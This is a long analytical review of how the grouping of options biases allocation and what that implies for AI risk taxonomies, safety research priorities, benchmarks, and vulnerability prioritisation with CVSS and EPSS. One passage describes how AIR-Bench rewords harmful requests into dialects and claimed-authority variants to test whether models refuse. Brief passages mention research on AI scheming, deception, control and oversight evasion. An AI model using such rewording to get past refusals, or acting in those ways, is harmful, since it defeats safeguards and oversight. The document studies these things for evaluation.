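Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005), in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, found that the bias in beliefs carries over to spending, even though people may have firm views about where money should go. In one experiment, graduate students advised a university on how to divide its financial aid among families with different incomes. One group saw five brackets for incomes up to $75,000 and one for everything above, while the other saw one bracket up to $75,000 and five above it. Participants were told that the brackets were arbitrary and that they could give any bracket 0% or 100%.

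The first group gave 95.9% of the aid to families with incomes up to $75,000, and the second gave them 47.7%. Neither group split the money equally among the income brackets, which would have given these families 83% in the first group and 17% in the second. Both groups favoured poorer families, but the share they gave them depended heavily on where the researchers had drawn the lines between brackets.

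In another experiment, people divided a donation between one international charity fund and four local ones. The international fund received 21% on average when all five appeared as separate options, and 55% when the four local funds appeared as subheadings under "local". Equal division between the main options would have given it 20% and 50%, so the participants' views about charity made little difference to the average.

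Fox and colleagues also found that the effect was weaker among people with more experience of choosing between the options, and among people whose preferences were stronger or came more readily to mind. Specialist funders have both experience and opinions, so they may be less affected, but later studies give less support to the finding about experience.

### How well the money experiments replicate

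Xing, Williams and colleagues (2020), in *Partition dependence in financial aid distribution to income categories*, repeated the financial aid experiment at Wesleyan University. They expected a weaker effect there because students had recently protested against a change in the university's aid policy and many received aid themselves. Among 121 participants, the group with five brackets below $75,000 gave 94.7% of the money to families under that line, and the other group gave 49.4%. These figures are almost the same as in the original experiment. The choice of brackets influenced students who received aid as much as those who did not.

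Another 98 people saw both sets of brackets side by side, and the last digit of their student number determined which set they filled in. Seeing that they could equally have been given the other set hardly changed the effect of the brackets, and the two groups gave 93.0% and 51.7%. Warning readers that a taxonomy's categories are somewhat arbitrary may therefore do little good.

In a larger replication, Li and Gilad Feldman repeated three of the 2005 experiments with 607 Americans recruited online (Li 2022, *Diversification bias and partition dependence*). The table gives the results as *Cohen's d*, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

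| Task | Original d | Replication d | Replicated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing financial aid among income brackets | 3.54 | 3.5 | Xing and colleagues |
| The same | 3.54 | 2.12 | Li |
| Dividing a donation among charities | 1.34 | 0.43 | Li |
| Chance that next week's hottest day is a weekday | 0.87 | 0.48 | Ding and Feldman |
| Chance that a job applicant gets an offer | 0.47 | 0.40 | Ding and Feldman |
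| Chance that Sunday is the hottest day | 0.55 | 0.25 | Ding and Feldman |
| Chance that a team wins a lacrosse title | 0.55 | 0.15 | Ding and Feldman |
| Chance that one company's shares rise the most | 0.55 | 0.08 | Ding and Feldman |

The 3.5 for Xing and colleagues is calculated from their averages and spreads. The last three rows share an original figure because the 2003 paper gave only a combined result for those questions. The effect on financial aid is very large and has appeared in four separate samples, including the original and both of Xing and colleagues' groups. Most of the other effects shrank to half their original size or less, as often happens when researchers repeat small studies with larger samples.

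Li's third experiment had people choose three wines from a grouped list. The grouping affected their choices, as it had in 2005, but this time people with more experience of wine were no less affected. This may be partly because of how experience was measured. Leonardo Cohen, a reviewer, questioned whether the number of bottles people had drunk showed that they were experts (Peer Community in Registered Reports, *Testing the replicability of diversification bias and partition dependence*, 2022).

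One of the original experiments has failed to replicate. Fox and colleagues had reported that people's choice of sweets depended on how the varieties were arranged in bowls. Reichelson, Zax and colleagues (2018), in *Partition Dependence in Consumer Choice*, ran three experiments (300 participants), one closely matched to the original, and found no such effect in adults. They dispute that this task reliably produces partition dependence, but not that partition dependence exists.

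Some evidence suggests that grouping options in a list affects the choices professionals make in their own field. Xing and colleagues describe an experiment in which primary care providers chose treatments for imaginary patients. The providers picked aggressive treatments less often when the menu grouped those treatments together than when it gave each its own line. Ding and Feldman describe another experiment in which experienced human resources staff, like other participants, chose a more varied set of job applicants when the list grouped them by a trait such as gender or nationality.

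### What this predicts for a taxonomy of AI hazards

The MIT AI Risk Repository splits AI system safety into six subdomains and misinformation into two. A funder who divided money equally among these eight subdomains would give AI system safety 75% of it, compared with 50% if the funder divided it equally between the two domains. Few funders would do exactly either, but if the formula for judged probabilities also holds for money, showing a funder the subdomains instead of the domains raises AI system safety's share by 25λ percentage points, whatever the funder believes about the hazards. With λ at 0.4, the increase is 10 percentage points.

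Across the whole Repository, an equal split among the 24 subdomains would give AI system safety 25% and misinformation 8%, while an equal split among the seven domains would give each 14%. The direction of the bias depends on which level of the taxonomy a reader uses. A funder could check for it by dividing the budget both ways and looking into any large difference. The financial aid results suggest that merely knowing about the other way of dividing it would not be enough to prevent the bias.

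A reader who knows nothing else about the hazards could reasonably take the number of headings in each domain as a weak clue to where work is needed. The income brackets were arbitrary, but a taxonomy may split a domain finely because it contains many distinct problems, each of which needs its own researchers. The number is a poor guide to likelihood, though, because a domain can contain many different problems that are all improbable.

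The car experiment gives a reason to keep lists long. People gave too little weight to causes missing from the diagram, so leaving improbable hazards off a list may lead readers to neglect them more than their probabilities warrant. Adding likelihoods does not remove this danger. The students and mechanics were estimating likelihoods, and their estimates were wrong because the diagram omitted some causes. Experts who put probabilities on an incomplete list of AI hazards could make the same error.

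These predictions are most plausible for a funder who divides a fixed budget by category, because participants in the financial aid experiment did the same. Many funders instead judge proposals one at a time and may never look at a list of hazards as they do. Individual researchers usually pick one problem to work on, and the evidence on choices is less consistent than the evidence on dividing money. Grouping affected people's choices of wines and treatments but not of sweets, and wording did not affect whether they took a bet. Experts who rate each hazard on a separate scale may also be less susceptible, because a high score for one hazard does not force a low score for another.

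The experiments on aid and charity also cannot show how much harm the bias does. Nobody knows the right way to divide financial aid, so the results show only that people's answers were inconsistent. The experiment by Elga, Zhu and Griffiths on budgets for existential risks comes closer because people's answers could be compared with a best answer. A more direct test would give two groups of grant-makers the same research budget and the same AI taxonomy, but split different domains into subdomains for each group, and then compare how the groups divided the money.

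## Studies comparing AI research attention with risk lists and recorded harms

Without such an experiment, the best evidence about real priorities comes from counting what people warn about, publish and test. Several teams have compared such counts with lists of hazards or records of harm and found large mismatches, but it is harder to tell what caused them.

### Developers' warnings, researchers' lists and recorded incidents

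*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compares the risks that developers report, the risks that researchers describe, and harms that have happened, sorting each into the seven domains of the MIT AI Risk Repository. The developers' risks come from Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models, many with a *model card* that describes the model and its limitations. The researchers' risks are the 967 entries that the Repository then contained, and the harms are 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database.

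Of the 461,181 model cards on the site in July 2024, only 64,116 had a section on risks, and about 85% of these sections had no real content, usually because the developer had left the template unfilled. The other 9,668 cards contained 37,401 mentions of risks, many of them copied from other cards. Rao and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to extract the mentions and assign them to domains, and they classified the incidents in a similar way. They checked 50 of the classified risks by hand and agreed with 84% of the labels. That is accurate enough to trust the large differences between the sources, but not differences of a few percentage points.

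| Domain | Developers' mentions | Researchers' entries | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity, plus AI system safety, failures and limitations | 81% | about 40% | 51% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Human-computer interaction | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

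The first row combines two domains because the researchers' figure is the remainder after subtracting the other five domains. Developers wrote mainly about bias (44% of mentions) and technical failures (37%). Both shares are the same in a version of the catalogue without duplicates, so copying does not explain this focus.

Developers rarely mentioned malicious use, although it accounts for more than a fifth of incidents. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation make up 15% of incidents, including one in which scammers used deepfake videos to cheat immigrants in Canada out of thousands of dollars. Such harms depend on what other people later do with a model, so its developer may not think of them.

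Researchers' entries match the incidents more closely on malicious use but much less closely on socioeconomic harm. Mismatches also occur within domains. Privacy leaks and attacks on AI systems each make up 6% of researchers' entries, but privacy leaks make up 7% of incidents and attacks only 1%.

Rao and colleagues describe researchers' emphasis on socioeconomic harm as forward-looking rather than excessive, because such harms take longer to appear, are harder to trace and rarely make the news. They see a blind spot where a risk makes up a smaller share of research than of recorded incidents, as with malicious use and misinformation, and call for more work on it.

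The evidence for a blind spot is somewhat better, because a high count of incidents at least shows that the harm is happening. But incident counts are a weak guide to how much research attention a harm deserves, whether the count is low, as for inequality, or high, as for fraud. Each incident counts once, whatever its severity. The database includes both a warehouse robot that injured workers by puncturing a can of bear spray and an image search for "CEO" in which the first woman to appear was a Barbie doll.

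The researchers' column also shows only which risks a framework lists, and a framework can list a risk that its author has not researched. Comparing the column with recorded harms therefore gives only indirect evidence about where research effort goes.

### State committees and the Repository

Policymakers' concerns differ from the Repository in other ways. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) read reports from the AI committees of 18 US states and recorded which of the Repository's 24 subdomains each report mentioned. They then compared the results with the share of the Repository's source documents (65 at the time) that mentioned each subdomain.

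| Subdomain | Repository documents | State reports |
|---|---|---|
| AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values | 48% | 0% |
| Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 33% | 5% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 40% | 44% |
| Lack of transparency or interpretability | 33% | 50% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 17% | 50% |

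With only 18 reports, many of the differences could be due to chance. Five of the 24 subdomains passed Migineishvili and colleagues' statistical cutoff, but it was loose enough that up to about five would pass even if the two sources had the same priorities. The absence of any report mentioning an AI that pursues its own goals is less likely to be due to chance. If each report had a 48% chance of mentioning one, the probability that none of the 18 would is below one in 100,000.

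Migineishvili and colleagues describe the hazards that the committees neglected as "high-risk, low-likelihood scenarios". The Repository gives no likelihoods, so this label is the researchers' own judgement. The committees may have made the same judgement, or thought that weapons and runaway AI were matters for the federal government. The people they heard from may also have influenced them. In New Jersey, 19 of the 35 outside contributors came from industry.

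Migineishvili and colleagues call the frequencies a rough proxy for attention, but the committees evidently did not base their agenda on the literature the Repository summarises. Some committees reported before the Repository existed, including Vermont's in 2020.

### What safety researchers publish

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers accepted from 2020 to 2025 by ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. They identified 2,182 safety papers and assigned each a main topic. Of these, 34.9% were on interpretability (the study of how models work inside), 19.3% on red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and 18.2% on training models to behave as intended.

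Only 28 papers, or 1.3%, focused mainly on a topic directly tied to catastrophe. Fourteen were about scheming and deception by AI systems, and eleven tested models for dangerous capabilities. Two were about control, which aims to keep an AI system from doing damage even if it tries to, and one was about biological risks. Silva and Oduro contrast this small share with the field's public justification for its work, which rests largely on catastrophic risk.

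The 1.3% probably understates the work on these dangers. Research on detecting deception from a model's internals could count as interpretability, because each paper has only one main topic. The count also leaves out preprints, workshops, industry reports and the conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where tests of dangerous capabilities might well appear. Interpretability and red-teaming are also methods that can each address many of the harms on a hazard list, so a count of papers by method is weak evidence of which harms the researchers had in mind.

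The result also depends on how a study defines safety. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed 383 mainly peer-reviewed papers published up to November 2023. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training data or corrupted images that cause a system to make classification errors. Silva and Oduro classified most work of this kind separately, as reliability, so their 2,182 safety papers exclude it.

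They also put discrimination, privacy and misinformation in a separate class, AI ethics, which has 4,226 papers. The two classes together have 6,408 papers, which can be roughly compared with the Repository's domains. Of these, 28% are on fairness and discrimination, and 3% are on misinformation and public discourse. Only 1.4% are on environmental and societal impact or on labour, or about 7% if papers on law, governance and copyright are included. Socioeconomic and environmental harm makes up 18% of the Repository's entries in Rao and colleagues' comparison, so there would be far more papers on it if researchers chose topics in proportion to the headings on lists. However, economists and lawyers mostly publish elsewhere, so part of the gap comes from the choice of conferences.

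In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) looked at whether researchers study AI after its release. They collected 9,439 generative AI papers published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five AI companies and six US universities, and classed 1,178 as safety and reliability research. The companies' safety research concentrated on aligning and testing models before release.

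They then searched titles and abstracts for words linked to areas they considered high-risk in real use, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion, copyright and false answers. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' papers matched.

Those percentages are shares of all the generative AI papers, including those on making models faster or more capable, not shares of safety research. The keyword search would also miss a paper on whether chatbots tell the truth unless its title or abstract contained a term such as "hallucinations" or "factual error". Strauss and colleagues chose the high-risk areas partly from lawsuits and companies' own warnings, without estimating how likely or severe the harms were. Their count shows that published work on these subjects is scarce, but it doesn't establish how much there should be.

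### Benchmarks built from lists

Lists influence research most directly through *benchmarks*, which are standard sets of questions or tasks for comparing models. Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2024) built one, *AIR-Bench 2024*, from a taxonomy of 314 types of risk found in eight government regulations and 16 company policies. For each type, language models drafted requests that a safe model should refuse, and people edited them until there were five to ten good ones. The team then made further versions of each request, some in unusual dialects and some claiming an authority's backing. The benchmark has 5,694 requests, or about 18 for each type of risk.

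A language model grades each answer. It gives 0 if the model under test helps with the request, 0.5 if the answer is ambiguous and 1 if the model refuses. The main score is the refusal rate, the percentage of answers that get a 1. If all the requests are pooled, the score is

R = Σ_c (n_c/N) r_c,

where r_c is the refusal rate for risk type c, n_c is the number of requests of that type and N is 5,694. The weight of each type is n_c/N. Since the numbers of requests are similar, every type has a weight of about 1/314, or 0.3%. A model that gives in to every request about suicide loses about as much as one that gives in to every request for hate speech about people's occupations.

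For comparison, the harm a model would do by complying with such requests is

H = Σ_c q_c h_c (1 − r_c),

where q_c is how often users make requests of type c and h_c is the average harm when the model complies. Ranking models by R gives the same order as ranking them by H only in special cases, such as when q_c × h_c is the same for every type. Suppose there are just two types, with q_c × h_c equal to 100 for one and 1 for the other. One model refuses 95% of the first type and 50% of the second, and another model does the reverse. Both score 72.5%, but the expected harm is 5.5 from the first model and about 50 from the second.

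The weights also depend on how finely the taxonomy divides each subject. A subject with 20 types gets about 6.4% of the score, and one with two types gets 0.6%. The taxonomy has a broader level with 45 categories, and averaging over those instead would give each 2.2%. The number of categories determines these weights completely, whereas the number of brackets only partly influenced the people who divided student aid in Fox, Ratner and Lieb's experiment.

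Equal weights suit some purposes, such as AIR-Bench's test of whether models follow rules, because a rule applies even if people seldom break it. Zeng and colleagues also publish the results for every type, so anyone with likelihoods and severities can calculate a weighted score. But developers who want a higher ranking may work on whichever types are easiest to improve, since all types count equally.

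Other studies use lists to look for gaps in existing benchmarks. Zeng and colleagues checked three earlier safety benchmarks against their 45 broader categories. The most comprehensive, SALAD-Bench, covered 71% of them, while HarmBench, which focuses particularly on catastrophic risks, covered 26%. Zeng and colleagues treat the gaps as shortcomings, but a benchmark that concentrates on the most severe harms will have low coverage by design. Without severity ratings, a reader cannot tell whether a gap is a sensible choice or an oversight.

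In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) similarly compared AI benchmarks with the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which lists capabilities and tendencies that could make a model dangerous. They used a language model to label 194,955 questions from six benchmarks by which of these each question tested, and a question could have more than one label. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions tested for hallucination and 31.2% for unreliable performance. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or carry out AI research.

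The choice of benchmarks largely explains this result. Four of the six test general knowledge or reasoning, and MMLU, a collection of exam questions, supplies 59% of the questions. Most MMLU questions were labelled as tests of hallucination because a wrong answer is a false statement. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that this confuses not knowing an answer with making one up. Their survey of company documents also showed that OpenAI and Anthropic used tests from SecureBio, which works on biological risks, but the six benchmarks did not include those tests.

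The zeros therefore describe only six popular benchmarks. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) presents a dashboard that groups existing safety benchmarks under four of the Code's risk categories, including loss of control.

### From mismatch to misdirection

A mismatch between research and incidents would show that research is misdirected only if incidents were a good guide to where research is needed. Incident records leave out harms that were unreported, were prevented or have yet to happen. Attacks on AI systems may make up only 1% of incidents partly because security researchers find weaknesses before criminals do, and moving those researchers to more common harms could make attacks more frequent. A high count also doesn't mean that more AI research would help much. Banks and police forces already work on fraud, for example, and may be better placed than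 AI researchers to reduce it.

Counts of papers are also a poor measure of spending. A paper by one student counts the same as a project that used a large team and millions of dollars of computing. Companies leave some of their safety work unpublished, and Strauss and colleagues cite signs that companies are keeping more of their findings internal. A count of conference papers can miss much of the work on a risk. For example, Silva and Oduro found one paper on biological risk, while at least two leading companies were testing their models for it.

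Even if money were misallocated, that would not show that lists were responsible, because none of these studies compares the priorities of people who used a list with those of similar people who did not. The timing gives little support to the idea that the Repository, the largest list, caused the pattern. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review, which includes many papers on noise and outliers, covers research only up to nine months before the Repository first appeared. Older and shorter lists could still have had an effect.

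A better test would track funders or laboratories before and after they adopted a list, and compare them with similar ones that never did. If the list influenced their choice of projects, the adopters' work should move towards its headings, particularly towards the subjects with the most headings. AIR-Bench shows that this can happen when people build a benchmark directly from a taxonomy, but it doesn't show how often other researchers work that way.

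### Other explanations for what researchers study

Commercial incentives explain part of the pattern. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies have little reason to publish research that could hurt sales or help someone sue them. Their figures fit this argument. False answers and coding errors make a product worse, and 1.6% of company papers mention them, compared with 0.8% of university papers. Misinformation mostly harms people other than the customer, and only 0.5% of company papers mention it, compared with 1.5% of university papers. But university researchers sell no chatbots, and only 6% of their papers covered any of the high-risk areas, so something else must also be holding this research back.

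One likely reason that research attention doesn't match recorded harms is that some risks are easier to measure. A researcher can test a published model on a benchmark within days, but a study of how chatbots affect vulnerable users over a year needs participants or company records, and outsiders seldom get the records. Silva and Oduro found that 93.8% of safety papers relied on automated metrics, while 0.8% used evidence from deployed systems and 1.1% studied people. Ease of measurement would also help explain the abundance of older work on noise and outliers, because anyone can add noise to images and measure how many more mistakes a classifier makes. If measurement is the main constraint, adding likelihoods to lists would change research less than giving outside researchers access to data on how people use AI.

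Researchers also tend to study what others in their field study and what its journals and conferences accept. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,780 papers on AI safety with 1,775 from the two main conferences on AI ethics. Terms for racial disparity, facial recognition and people's ability to contest automated decisions appeared almost only in the ethics papers, and terms for catastrophic risks and hidden "backdoors" in models almost only in the safety papers. By the study's measure, 95.4% of the papers did not engage in any depth with the other field. A researcher's choice of hazard may therefore depend more on training and colleagues than on any list.

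The counts also depend on where each community publishes. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that the newest safety research often appears as preprints and blog posts, so they added preprints from the websites of 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A count limited to conference main tracks, like Silva and Oduro's, will miss much of this work.

Strauss and colleagues also blame a philosophy that puts improbable catastrophes ahead of present harms. This seems to conflict with Silva and Oduro, who found almost no papers on catastrophe. The disagreement is mostly about how to classify research on alignment and interpretability. Strauss and colleagues trace alignment research to fears of extinction, while Silva and Oduro classify it by method, so the same papers can look too concerned with catastrophe or hardly concerned with it. Neither team asked the researchers which harms they hoped to prevent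 or how likely they thought those harms were.

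## What changed when other fields added likelihoods to their hazard lists

Computer security and environmental protection both worked from lists of hazards for years before anyone systematically estimated which hazards posed the largest risks. With likelihoods added, computer security teams could catch many more of the flaws that attackers use for the same amount of work. Staff at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ranked problems by risk and found that their ranking was very different from the agency's priorities, but the law left the agency little room to change those priorities.

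### Software flaws ranked by severity

A software vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use to break into or disrupt a computer system. Most publicly reported flaws receive an entry in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, which had 192,035 entries at the end of 2022, according to Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2023) in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*. Companies cannot keep up even with the flaws in their own systems, and on average fix about 15.5% of them in a month.

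Many companies use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates severity from 0 to 10, to decide which security flaws to fix first. Its most used part, the base score, depends on how easy an attack would be (for example, whether the attacker needs a password) and how much damage it could do. The base score does not depend on whether anyone is attacking the flaw, so a flaw that no attacker has ever used can score 9.8.

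The CVE list with CVSS scores was therefore better than an unweighted list, because it included severity. The missing likelihoods still mattered a great deal, because attackers ignore most flaws. Jacobs and colleagues found that between July 2016 and December 2022, security companies' sensors detected attempts to exploit 12,243 of the 192,035 flaws, or 6.4%. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck puts the share at about 1.4%. The figures differ partly because Jacobs and colleagues counted every flaw that drew an attempt, successful or not, while VulnCheck counts entries in its own catalogue of exploited flaws.

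### Two sources of likelihood

In November 2021 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) began publishing the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue. It lists flaws that attackers are known to have used, but does not estimate what attackers will do next.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System, or *EPSS*, supplies that estimate by giving each flaw on the CVE list a probability that someone will try to exploit it within the next 30 days. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, publishes new scores every day. The third version, released in 2023, used 1,477 pieces of information about each flaw, including its age, the maker of the software, the words in its description, its CVSS ratings, mentions on Twitter, and whether anyone had published code for attacking it. A machine-learning program compared this information with the sensors' records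 of attacks to learn which combinations tended to precede one.

Jacobs and colleagues trained the program on data up to October 2022, used it to score every flaw as of 1 December, and compared the scores with the attacks of the next 30 days. The scores were well calibrated, meaning that, for example, attackers tried to exploit about 30% of the flaws with a score near 30%. The *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecasts and what happened, was 0.016, where lower is better. Giving every flaw the same 4% probability, roughly the share that attackers tried to exploit that month, would have scored about 0.04.

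### What likelihoods added

The developers of EPSS compare rules for choosing what to fix on three measures. If a rule selects a set S from a list of N flaws, and attackers target a set A in the next 30 days, then

effort = |S| / N,
coverage = |S ∩ A| / |A|,
efficiency = |S ∩ A| / |S|.

Suppose a list has 1,000 flaws and attackers target 40 of them. A rule that selects 100 flaws, including 30 of those 40, has 10% effort, 75% coverage and 30% efficiency.

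The table gives results from the December 2022 test and from a later one in *Introducing EPSS v4*, which Empirical Security, the company that now develops EPSS, released with the fourth version in March 2025. The row for random choice is calculated from the number of flaws that attackers targeted in December 2022.

| Rule for what to fix | Test | Effort | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
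| Random choice | 2022 | 15% | 15% | 4% |
| CVSS of 9.1 or more | 2022 | about 15% | 33.5% | 6.1% |
| Highest EPSS scores (third version) | 2022 | about 15% | 90.4% | 24.1% |
| Everything in KEV | 2022 | 0.5% | 5.9% | 53.2% |
| CVSS of 7 or more | 2025 | 50.7% | 74.6% | 6% |
| Highest EPSS scores (fourth version) | 2025 | 6% | about 75% | 47% |

With the same effort, ranking by severity caught a third of the flaws that attackers targeted, while ranking by likelihood caught nine-tenths. In 2025, a company would have had to fix half of the listed flaws to catch about three-quarters of the targeted ones using CVSS, which scores severity, but only 6% using EPSS, which estimates likelihood. The KEV catalogue was efficient but covered little, because it had fewer than 900 entries while attackers targeted almost 8,000 flaws in a single month.

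These tests favour EPSS in some ways. EPSS's developers ran them and judged the scores against the same kind of sensor data used to train it. The tests also compared rules on paper, so they do not show that companies using EPSS suffered fewer break-ins. Finally, they ranked flaws by the CVSS base score alone, as people did in practice, although CVSS's designers advise against it.

In a harder test, *Ties at the Top* (Martinuz and Ceravolo, 2026) ranked 38,368 flaws published between mid-March and December 2025 by the CVSS and EPSS scores available 30 days after publication. It left out flaws already in KEV, selected the top 5% of each ranking (1,919 flaws), and counted how many of these CISA added to KEV in the following 180 days. The EPSS selection included 16 of the 40 additions, and the CVSS selection included 5. A random selection would include two on average. The two selections shared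 only 268 flaws, so a company that switched from severity to likelihood would work on mostly different flaws.

CVSS also separated the worst flaws poorly. It has at most 101 possible scores, and 3,743 of the flaws scored exactly 9.8. Most of the CVSS selection came from this group, and Martinuz and Ceravolo filled those places with the flaws published first. The luckiest choice would have raised the number caught to 9, still well short of 16.

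EPSS had no such advantage among flaws published in the first quarter of 2026. It selected 3 of the 11 that CISA later added, and CVSS selected 4. With so few additions, the result is weak evidence about which system is better, since CVSS could have selected anywhere from 1 to 5 with a different choice among the tied flaws. In both periods, more than half of the later additions were in neither selection. EPSS did much worse here than in its developers' tests, probably in part because a new flaw has no history of attacks for EPSS to use in its predictions.

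### Weaknesses of EPSS

EPSS can be trained only on attacks that somebody detects. CERT/CC (2022), a US centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, pointed out that the sensors recognise an attack by its signature, and that only about 10% of flaws had a signature. The records would show no attacks on the other 90%, however many took place. EPSS can give such a flaw a high score if it resembles flaws with detected attacks, but nobody can check that score against the records.

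The sensors also belong to particular companies' customers, which CERT/CC guessed were mostly ordinary offices in North America. It warned against relying on EPSS to protect factories, hospitals or infrastructure. It also noted that flaws in internet-connected devices often received low scores even when attackers were known to be using those flaws. CERT/CC was criticizing the second version of EPSS, and the developers have since added more sources, including detections of malware and of attacks on individual machines.

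Outsiders cannot easily check how much these changes helped, because FIRST does not publish the data or the code. Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, also note that EPSS does not estimate the impact of an attack. A company that followed EPSS alone would ignore impact, the opposite mistake to following CVSS alone. Suppose, with invented figures, that one flaw has a 50% chance of an attack costing $1,000 and another has a 1% chance of an attack costing $1 million. The expected losses are $500 and $10,000, so the flaw with the much lower EPSS score should be fixed first.

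### The flood of new flaws in 2026

AI has made it much easier to find security flaws. By 13 November, VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries on the CVE list for 2026, while a separate count gave 48,150 for all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck told *The Register* that AI-assisted searching was behind most of the increase. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) also reports that major organisations disclosed about 1,300 high- or critical-severity flaws in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before Anthropic released its Claude Mythos model to selected organisations.

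Ranking by severity becomes less practical as the list grows. If half of the new flaws still score 7 or more, fixing all of those would mean fixing about 50,000 from 2026 alone. VulnCheck finds that the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, so the number exploited has roughly doubled along with the list. Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks exploitation, does not calculate this share, because the CVE list has grown partly because more organisations can now add entries, which makes the comparison less reliable.

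Official advice now gives more weight to likelihood. A security guide Anthropic published in April 2026 recommends fixing everything in KEV first and then using EPSS to rank the rest, as O'Reilly describes. In June, CISA (2026) ordered federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and put off lower-risk ones. Agencies must consider whether the system can be reached from the internet, whether the flaw is in KEV, whether an attacker could automate the whole attack, and how much control the attacker would gain. They have three days to fix the worst cases. The rule combines likelihood, exposure and severity without requiring a numerical probability. In September, CISA also retired its weekly bulletin of new flaws.

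The fifth version of EPSS, released in June 2026, covers more than 318,000 flaws. Empirical Security reports in *EPSS V5 Is Here* that this version scored 0.633 and the fourth version 0.514 on the same data, where random guessing would score about 0.025 and a perfect ranking would score 1. The developers need to keep updating EPSS because attackers change their habits, and they found that the third version had become slightly less accurate over two years. A single flaw's score can change much faster. Martinuz and Ceravolo describe a flaw published in December 2025 whose EPSS score rose from 3.5% after a week to 63.8% after a month. CISA added it to KEV in March 2026.

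Even good evidence of likelihood does not guarantee action. *Patching by severity is over* (Heaton, 2026) cites Verizon's annual data breach report, which shows that organisations fully fixed only 26% of KEV flaws in 2025 and that the median time to fix a flaw rose from 32 to 43 days.

### The EPA's ranking of environmental problems

For *Unfinished Business* (1987), EPA staff divided the agency's field into 31 problems, such as hazardous waste sites, pesticides and indoor air pollution. Separate groups used their judgement to rank the problems by the risk they posed of cancer, other harm to health, damage to ecosystems, and harm to welfare, such as damage to crops and property. The groups had good data on few of the problems, so their rankings were mostly informed opinions about the size of each risk, without the tested probabilities that EPSS provides.

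The staff's rankings did not match the agency's priorities. The staff judged hazardous waste sites to be a relatively low risk, yet the sites received much public attention and federal money. Indoor air pollution and pesticides seemed riskier but received far less of both. The agency's priorities were closer to public opinion polls than to the staff's rankings. The public was very worried about chemical waste and accidents at chemical plants, and much less worried about indoor air pollution and global warming.

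The staff did not conclude that all of this was a mistake. They noted that some problems may have looked small because the agency was already working on them, so the ranking could show where extra work might help but not where cuts would be safe.

William Reilly, who became head of the EPA in 1989, asked the agency's Science Advisory Board to review the rankings. The board set up a committee of 39 scientists and other experts, which published *Reducing Risk* (1990). Reilly had asked for a comparison of ways to reduce risks as well as of the risks themselves, so the review also considered tractability, which a ranking by risk leaves out. The United States was then spending about $100 billion a year in public and private money on environmental protection.

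The two reports seem to have changed the debate more than the budget. GAO, the US Congress's auditor, traced the gap between risks and priorities partly to the law. The EPA's powers came from about a dozen statutes, each with its own standards, so it had little freedom to move resources between problems. Morgenstern (1987), in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency*, had named the same obstacle, along with political pressure, bureaucratic habits and poor data. Better information about risk could fix only the poor data.

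The rankings did have political effects. A Louisiana State University law site describes *Unfinished Business* as a pivotal report that later became a "cudgel" for people who wanted to require cost-benefit analysis for every environmental protection.

### Values inside the rankings

Critics objected that the rankings presented value judgements as science. Nobody can measure whether ten cases of cancer are worse than a dead lake, so anyone who puts both on one scale has to decide how much each matters. Keeping separate rankings for cancer, other illness, ecosystems and welfare avoided part of this problem, but even within one ranking the staff had to weigh deaths against illnesses, or harm now against harm to later generations. Stirling calls this ambiguity. The Science Advisory Board acknowledged the problems of ranking risks in its own findings.

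Another objection was that ranking by total harm ignores who bears it. Suppose one pollutant kills ten people a year across a country of 250 million, and a waste site kills two people a year in a town of 2,000. The pollutant ranks higher, but each resident of the town has a one in 1,000 chance of dying from the site each year, 25,000 times the average person's chance of dying from the pollutant. If the residents are also poor and had no say in where the site went, many people would rank the waste site first.

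Public concern about waste sites may therefore have been partly a judgement about fairness. Some of it was probably also error, since people's estimates of risk tend to follow news coverage. The mismatch between experts and the public does not show how much came from each. An agency can at least make its choices visible by publishing its estimate of harm separately from the weights it gives to different victims and kinds of damage.

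### The cost of poor allocation

In *The Opportunity Costs of Haphazard Social Investments in Life-Saving* (1996), Tammy Tengs and John Graham compared what the United States spent on 185 life-saving measures with the best use of the same money. They estimated that the best allocation would save about 60,000 more lives a year.

The potential gain is so large because some measures cost far more than others for each year of life they save. *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) collected estimates for 587 measures. The median cost of saving one year of life was $19,000 for medical treatments, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxins.

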